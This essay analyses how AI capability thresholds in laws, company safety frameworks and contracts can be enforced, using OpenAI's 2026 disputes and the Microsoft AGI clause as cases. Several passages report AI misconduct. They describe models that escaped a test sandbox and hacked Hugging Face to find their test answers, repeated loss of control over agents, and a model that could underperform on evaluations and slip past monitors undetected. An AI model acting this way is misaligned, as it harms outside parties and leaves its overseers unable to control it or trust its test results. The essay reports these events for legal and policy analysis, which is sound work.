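# Writing AI capability thresholds that courts and auditors can adjudicate

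## What a capability threshold is and who can enforce it

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a duty or right begins, changes or ends. Such thresholds appear in private contracts, statutes, regulations and the safety policies that AI companies publish. The event that brings the consequences into force is called the trigger. Lawyers have long experience with other triggers, such as a sales target that entitles the seller of a business to a further payment. Ability is harder to measure than sales because the result depends on who tests the system, how hard they try and what they count as success.

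OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to sort its models by risk, contains a threshold of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. Reaching that level can oblige OpenAI to add safeguards against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. A watchdog group and the company soon disagreed about whether OpenAI had added them for GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

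A judge hearing that disagreement would need the wording in force on the day of release and a definition of "High" that she could apply without being a security researcher. She would have to know whether the level describes the model on its own or the model in the hands of a skilled attacker with good tools. She would also need test results or other evidence, and a rule for what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Altman's announcement would spare her much of this, since the company itself had classified the model. If OpenAI had placed the model one level lower, someone outside the company would have had to prove the classification wrong and would have needed a legal right to bring the case. That right depends on where the threshold appears.

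### Contracts and company frameworks

A party to a private contract can enforce a capability threshold through an ordinary claim for breach. For example, a cloud provider might give a customer a discount until the customer's AI model "can do the work of a software engineer". If they disagree about whether the model can do that work, either can ask a court, or an arbitrator if the contract provides for one, for damages or a declaration of who is right. Because the parties write the contract, they can also choose the test, who decides whether it has been met, and what evidence counts. The best-known example is the clause that tied some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence.

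If a company posts a safety framework on its website and then ignores its own threshold, a reader ordinarily has no contract to sue on, although a customer can get one by writing the framework into a purchase agreement. Vague wording also makes these frameworks hard to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development. The scores measure what the documents commit a company to, and a company may behave better than its text, but an enforcer has only the text to work with.

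### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives these documents legal force. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", roughly a company that trains the very largest models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

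SB 53 lets each company decide what level of capability counts as dangerous, then penalizes the company if it ignores that level. The company may also change the level, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

An awkward side effect of this arrangement is that more precise commitments expose a company to more legal risk. If a company promises to act once a model passes a named test, the Attorney General has a specific breach to try to prove. A promise to act "as appropriate" gives the Attorney General very little to work with. Stelling and colleagues considered it legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing California.

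New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's framework duty almost word for word, but it adds that a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. A New York regulator could therefore argue that a threshold too loose to apply violates the law. The bill also lets an office within the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, which could define "in detail". A separate proposal published in May, S. 10456 (New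 York State Senate, 2026), would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

The EU's AI Act goes further by putting a capability threshold in the statute itself. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high impact capabilities". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a model can qualify through an evaluation with suitable technical tools or through a European Commission decision that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A European regulator therefore has some external criteria for judging the framework, while California's Attorney General must rely mostly on the company's own.

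| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The Attorney General alone | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The Attorney General; private parties cannot sue under the Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Duties apply since August 2025; the Act as adopted in 2024 starts the power to fine on 2 August 2026 |

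The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. A company whose revenue is right at California's threshold would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation. New York's penalties were originally ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California may tighten its rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law after its models hacked another firm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

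### Misleading statements

A company that misses its own threshold has often also told the public that all is well, and that statement can be the basis for a separate claim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

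That exemption covers only statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own threshold could defeat the false-statement claim and still owe a penalty for breaking its framework. Loose wording helps the company against both claims, because more readings are reasonable and fewer actions clearly breach the framework.

States can also try to enforce a company's safety commitments through general consumer law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. The caption cites the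 state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law, along with restitution, surrender of profits and court orders to stop the practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty will depend on how many violations the court counts.

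This route appeals to enforcers because it can avoid the threshold altogether. The state has to show that an assurance misled people, and it may be able to do so without proving that any model reached "High" or any other level. The framework laws leave the route open. SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those under other law, and New York has the same provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

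### Precision before the event or argument after it

People write thresholds that are hard to apply partly because such thresholds take less work to write. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of law by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers settle what is permissible before anybody acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, they leave much of that decision to a court afterward. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because people must guess how a court will see their conduct and the court must then work it out. Detailed rules are therefore worth writing where the same situation comes up constantly, as it does on a road.

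Robert Scott and George Triantis applied similar reasoning to contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Parties can spend money on negotiating precise terms at the start or on litigating vague ones later. A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary, like "tall". A precise term fixes in advance which facts will show whether a party performed, while a vague term leaves the court to choose those facts later, when it knows what happened. Scott and Triantis also treated the procedure for a later lawsuit, including who must prove what, as something the parties can design when they write the contract.

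*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) summarises a newer economic model, by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, that complicates this trade-off. In the model, even tiny drafting costs make an imprecise contract the best choice, however much money is at stake. Each extra level of performance needs wording to separate it from all the others, so the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, while each new level improves fewer decisions than the last. The cost of proving a breach, by itself, still leads to complete contracts. Under this model, a framework with two or three broad levels need not be evidence of bad faith.

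These considerations conflict for capability thresholds. A framework governs a handful of model releases a year, each unlike the last, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. But a developer about to spend a fortune on training wants to know beforehand which duties will follow, and that favours a rule. California's legislature compromised in SB 53, which uses numbers to decide which companies it covers but leaves those companies to describe dangerous capabilities. For the numerical part, the law directs the state's Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can know that a definition applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are also useful for judging capability thresholds, and most published thresholds would do poorly on outside verification.

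### Proxies, basis risk and proof

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both of the main ways to write a threshold. One definition covered models that could, for example, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. This definition names the capability that worries the drafter, but experts can disagree about whether a model meets it. The other definition used the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the real concern. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to drift from its purpose.

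Basis risk is the chance that a proxy is triggered when the real concern is absent, or is not triggered when the concern is present. The attack on Hugging Face is an example of the second case. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines largely by death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, hundreds of AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems, but the state's position was that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

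The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. SB 53's whistleblower protection shows how a drafter can combine the two. An employee who claims retaliation must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that the protected disclosure contributed to the company's action. The burden then shifts to the company, which must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

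The same statute contains no comparable provision for capability thresholds. The plaintiff in an ordinary civil case carries the burden of proof, so an Attorney General who believes a model has crossed a company's threshold would have to prove it, while the company holds the model and most of the test records.

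## How the wording of OpenAI's safety thresholds was disputed in 2026

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Twice in 2026, outsiders argued that OpenAI had failed to follow the cybersecurity levels, and both sides based their arguments on this version.

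### The two levels and their duties

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must then have security controls against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse by customers. It must also have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model itself causes harm without any malicious user, for instance by deceiving its operators.

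The Critical threshold has two tests. The first is whether the model, "without human intervention", can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is whether the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

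Two honest experts could disagree about almost every qualifier in these definitions.

| Words | Reading that makes the level easier to reach | Reading that makes it harder to reach |
|---|---|---|
| "hardened" | Kept up to date, with ordinary defences | Defended by specialists who watch for intruders; High has "reasonably hardened", so the bare word must mean more |
| "many" | Several products | A large share of the important systems in use |
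| "critical systems" | Widely used software, such as a browser | Systems that run power grids, hospitals or armies |
| "all severity levels" | The most serious exploits are enough, since milder ones are easier | Someone must demonstrate exploits at every level |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody helps during the attack | Nobody helps at all, even by supplying tools or picking the target |
| "novel" | A new combination of known techniques | A technique that no attacker has used before |

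The word "or" joins the two Critical tests, so a model that passes either one is Critical. A company denying that its model is Critical has to show that the model passes neither. The limits "many", "all severity levels" and "without human intervention" appear only in the first test.

### February: which safeguards did High require?

OpenAI's formal position when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February was more cautious than the announcement by Altman that Fortune (2026) quoted. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of High capability but was treating the model as High because it could not rule that out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three tests of hacking skill, but OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

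The framework's duties apply to systems that "reach" High, so a lawyer could argue that they do not cover a model that a company treats as High but that may not have reached it. OpenAI instead accepted that the High safeguards applied and disputed which safeguards those were.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI was required to have misalignment safeguards and did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel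 of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing in a post quoted by Nolan that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The disagreement comes from the layout of a table with columns for capability, risk, and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model with both abilities could get around its monitoring and its sandboxes (sealed test environments). The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and contains no condition about autonomy.

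OpenAI's reading has some support. The heading of the last column describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row depends on autonomy. If a model lacks autonomy, the safeguards have no listed risk to reduce.

Two other passages in the framework favour the Midas Project. A separate table calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. However, this requirement appears in a row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could say that it concerns only autonomous models. An appendix gives stronger support. It lists the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by evaluations. OpenAI can therefore satisfy the duty by showing that a model cannot act alone,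 which suggests that the duty exists whether or not the model is autonomous.

The two readings place the burden of proof on different parties. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must produce evaluations showing that the model lacks autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading, an enforcer must show that the model has it before any duty arises.

The evidence in February could not have settled the question. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy, but also wrote there that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security lab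 Irregular. Because the evidence was mixed, the outcome of a case would probably depend on which side had the burden of proof.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, and under it OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. OpenAI's main protection inside the company was monitoring that reviewed the model's actions afterward. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

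OpenAI also put its clarification in a system card on release day, although SB 53 would have allowed it to amend the framework instead. It presented the clarification as what the text had always meant, which avoided conceding that it had changed its commitment. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

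### July: had OpenAI's models reached Critical?

The second dispute followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that fetched software for them. They used the flaw to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

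Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that several specialists thought this met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" supported this view because the model had worked alone over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-day exploits together. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. If the specialists were right, OpenAI had to halt development of the models.

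Johnston also made the best argument against his own reading. The first Critical test requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used in July may not have been severe enough. A court might want a kernel-level exploit, which gives the attacker control of the core of an operating system. The framework's risk column also supports a strict reading, because it describes the danger as exploits for "all software", and a single break-in, however skilful, is weak evidence that a model can attack many systems.

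But the critics have a stronger case on the second test, to which the severity argument does not apply. The models had been given a task, and they worked out for themselves that attacking Hugging Face might help. The framework's example of a novel operation is one that uses "novel zero-days", and the models had used at least one.

OpenAI could still contest the second test. It could argue that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, or that the models' methods were not novel, since they included using stolen credentials, an old technique. It could also argue that a detailed hacking exercise is more than a general goal. The framework defines none of these terms, so a judge would have to rely on expert witnesses.

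OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the Critical standard. It promised a technical report after its review. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, as High. It did not separately mention the more capable unreleased model that had also taken part.

The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had defended its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but now its models had attacked another company for days without direction. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. Even on OpenAI's own reading, the framework required misalignment safeguards for these models if OpenAI was using them internally on a large scale, but it does not define "large-scale" either.

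### Astra's designation as Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

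The firm designation came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also described the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits.
- Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities.
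- In assessments led by experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and gained the ability to run commands on the computer underneath when the browser opened a web file.
- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into root, the account with full control of the machine.

OpenAI restated both Critical tests but did not specify which one Astra had met. Most of the evidence concerns finding flaws and building exploits, which fits the first test. But that test requires "many" critical systems, and the examples OpenAI described come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI wrote in its plain-language summary that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the test's "without human intervention", and the summary also omits the test's phrase "all severity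 levels".

This supports the July critics. If exploits in a few well-defended products were enough for OpenAI in September, it can hardly insist that other models first show exploits at every level of severity in a long list of systems. OpenAI could answer, perhaps correctly, that Astra's results were much stronger than anything the July attack had shown. But it would then be arguing about how capable the model was, and could no longer rely on the literal wording of the threshold.

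OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. It had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had not found that Astra did this unprompted more than earlier models, and its tests suggested that Astra respected security limits better. Still, any threshold based on test scores is less reliable if a model can hide its ability.

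### California's lawsuit

California filed its unfair-competition and public-nuisance suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). In the complaint's introduction, the Attorney General does not specify which of its "own internal policies" OpenAI broke, or mention the Preparedness Framework or its thresholds.

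The introduction alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, the company has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A public nuisance is, roughly, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Neither claim inherently depends on a threshold, so the state does not have to persuade a judge which column of a table "in conjunction with" belongs in. It can use logs, emails and published assurances as evidence.

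It also avoids SB 53's narrow duty to report incidents, which, according to KQED, excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would also raise the preliminary question of whether the Preparedness Framework is the document that SB 53 makes binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but called the framework voluntary in July.

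The wording of the thresholds could become an issue in the case again. The "unlawful" part of the competition law allows a plaintiff to rely on a breach of another statute. If the state used SB 53 in this way, OpenAI could raise all its arguments about the text. It could raise the same arguments if the state tried to prove the breach of "internal policies" by pointing to the High or Critical duties.

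Private groups have even more reason to use general consumer law because they cannot enforce SB 53. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property.

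### The drafting faults

OpenAI could have avoided the February dispute by adding one clause to the safeguards column. A condition on a duty belongs in the sentence that creates the duty, since readers will treat a neighbouring explanation as background. But the clause would not have settled when the safeguards were required, because OpenAI's reading makes the duty depend on long-range autonomy, which the company had no robust way to measure. A drafter who adds such a condition also needs to name a test for it, or at least decide who loses if no good test exists.

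The framework also has no rule for uncertain results. After reviewing a model's evaluations, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may do one of three things: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or recommend more research. Twice, OpenAI instead announced that it "cannot rule out" the capability. In February, this conclusion led the company to apply the High safeguards it thought relevant. In August, the same conclusion about Critical led to a partial pause, although the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical. OpenAI may have had good practical reasons for the difference, but an auditor could not find them in the framework.

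It is also unclear when a model "reaches" a level. The date could be when the model acquires the ability, when tests first suggest it, or when the company formally designates the model. The date matters for Astra because OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, three weeks after it announced that it could not rule out Critical and four days before it designated the model. If the duty to halt began with the designation, the restart came too early to breach it. If the duty began when Astra acquired the ability, OpenAI has to show that something had ended the halt before the restart. Another section of the framework applies even earlier, requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

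It is also unclear what ends the halt. Under the table of thresholds, development may resume once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, so on a literal reading the company could restart training as soon as it had written a standard, before putting the safeguards in place. Other passages require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the safeguards must exist and work. OpenAI reported that it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the August restart, which may satisfy both versions. To check this, an outsider would need to know what those requirements were and whether they met a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. When OpenAI published version 2, it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

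## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI wrote its High and Critical levels itself and can change them without anyone's agreement, but it had to negotiate the capability threshold in its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. That threshold was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If OpenAI reached it, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through seven years of announcements and press reports. During that time, the companies rewrote it twice and then dropped it.

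### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract from that year became public during a trial in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract repeats the charter's definition almost exactly, but in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system". According to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

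Microsoft stood to lose a great deal under the clause. It eventually invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, which it could use through 2030 unless the clause was triggered. But The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The definition gives a judge little to apply. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most tasks, most hours or most wages, and a model could pass by one measure and fail by another. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 commentary, argued that the real test of such a system is its use in the economy, but that legal or ethical concerns may slow that use even if the system could do the work.

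OpenAI's board could have abused its power by declaring AGI early to take back the technology, or by staying silent to keep a valuable partner happy. The published terms named no test for AGI, so it would have been hard for Microsoft to prove that a declaration was premature, or for an outsider to prove that one was overdue.

### 2023: the ability to earn $100 billion

The next version replaced the philosophical question with a financial test. Willison quotes a report by The Information that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

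This protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay investors everything they were due. But profit is a poor proxy for AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising on a mediocre chatbot, while a laboratory could lose money by giving away a highly capable system.

The test was also less precise than it looks. It reportedly depended on whether OpenAI's systems were able to earn $100 billion, which an accountant could not check the way they can check past earnings. Someone would have to forecast prices, customers, competition and computing costs over some number of years. OpenAI could commission an optimistic forecast and Microsoft a pessimistic one, and a judge would have to choose between them.

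The target may also have been rising. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that a January 2023 Microsoft memo put the company's target return at $92 billion. According to California Insider, that amount would rise by 20% a year from 2025, plus inflation, until OpenAI met it. Four 20% increases would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold rose with the amount owed to investors, each year of delay made it harder to meet, regardless of what the models could do.

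### October 2025: an expert panel

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI, so OpenAI no longer had the final decision (OpenAI, 2025). The new agreement also made a declaration less important, because it let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models and products even after AGI.

| Term | When it would end, according to the announcement |
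|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | 2032, with or without AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including exclusive hosting of OpenAI's programming interface | "until" AGI |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | When the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | When the panel verifies AGI |
| Computing limits on any AGI Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | When AGI is "declared" |

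The announcement refers variously to the arrival of AGI, its declaration and its verification. If OpenAI declared AGI in June and the panel agreed in December, the companies could disagree about when exclusivity ended. The contract may be more precise than the announcement, which only summarizes it.

An outside panel was an improvement on a board judging its own company, but its value depends on who appoints the experts and what they must decide. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out at the time that the companies had not explained who would choose the experts. The announcement also lacks a definition of AGI, a standard of proof, a deadline and a rule for a divided panel. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process remain the same, but they published neither.

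OpenAI could still influence the result, because it chose when to make a declaration and held the model and most of the evidence. It also had a strong motive to seek verification, since about 20% of its revenue went to Microsoft and verification would end those payments. Microsoft had the opposite motive. The two chief executives also disagreed about what AGI was. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", while Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said earlier that year that the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10%.

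### April 2026: dates and dollars

The companies then stopped making payments depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the terms in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the share is still 20% and that the companies did not specify the cap.

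A court can settle nearly every dispute about these terms by checking dates and audited accounts. OpenAI might still try to book revenue late or through a partner, but courts and accountants have long experience with that. In exchange for this certainty, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive position and accepted a limit on what it would receive.

The companies also gave up the clause's original purpose. The 2019 terms excluded AGI from a commercial licence, in line with OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that it benefits everyone. Under the 2026 terms, Microsoft can use whatever models OpenAI develops until 2032, however capable they are. A drafter who cares about the capability itself, such as a safety regulator, cannot solve the problem by dropping the capability condition.

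### Why no court has ruled on AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, sued the company in February 2024. His *Complaint* (2024) asked a California court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

Musk's evidence did not fit the contract's definition. He cited GPT-4's results on the bar exam (90th percentile), a graduate admissions test (99th percentile in the verbal part) and a sommelier exam (77%). Good exam results do not show that a system can work autonomously or outperform people at most paid work. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, "yet still incomplete", version of AGI.

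Musk's other difficulty was that he was not a party to the licence, and he accepted in his own complaint that it left OpenAI's board to decide whether AGI had been reached. He argued that the board could no longer decide independently, because Altman had picked its new members and Microsoft had approved them. To rule for him on this point, the court would have had to take the decision away from the board named in a contract between other parties and apply the definition of AGI itself. In a complaint reproduced by HackerNoon, Musk conceded that the board had made no finding of AGI.

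Musk dropped this case before any ruling and sued again in federal court. By the time the second case reached trial in 2026, it concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, The Information reported. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal would have to overturn the finding on the deadline before any court considered the merits.

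Only Microsoft and OpenAI had a clear right to bring the question to a judge. They renegotiated instead, and OpenAI never announced a formal declaration of AGI that Microsoft could have challenged.

### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026, OpenAI was negotiating a possible second AGI trigger with Amazon. Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which cited The Information.

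The signed agreement, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), confirms the listing condition. It also requires Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days of being notified of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon redacted the event's definition in the public filing, stating that the omitted information was "not material". Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the hidden milestone. But his words do not rule out a deal in which AGI would trigger a payment.

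In the rest of the agreement, the parties prepared carefully for a dispute. OpenAI had to give notice within two business days of the event. Any lawsuit would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court that sits without a jury. The court would not interpret ambiguous wording against whichever party had drafted it. Either party could ask the court to order the other to meet its obligations. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

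These terms were never tested. Amazon disclosed on 31 July that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. The agreement let Amazon buy shares at any time, while a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required it to buy all of them at once. The partial payment in the second quarter was therefore probably voluntary. The final payment may also have been voluntary, or the hidden milestone may have been met.

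### What a panel would have faced in September 2026

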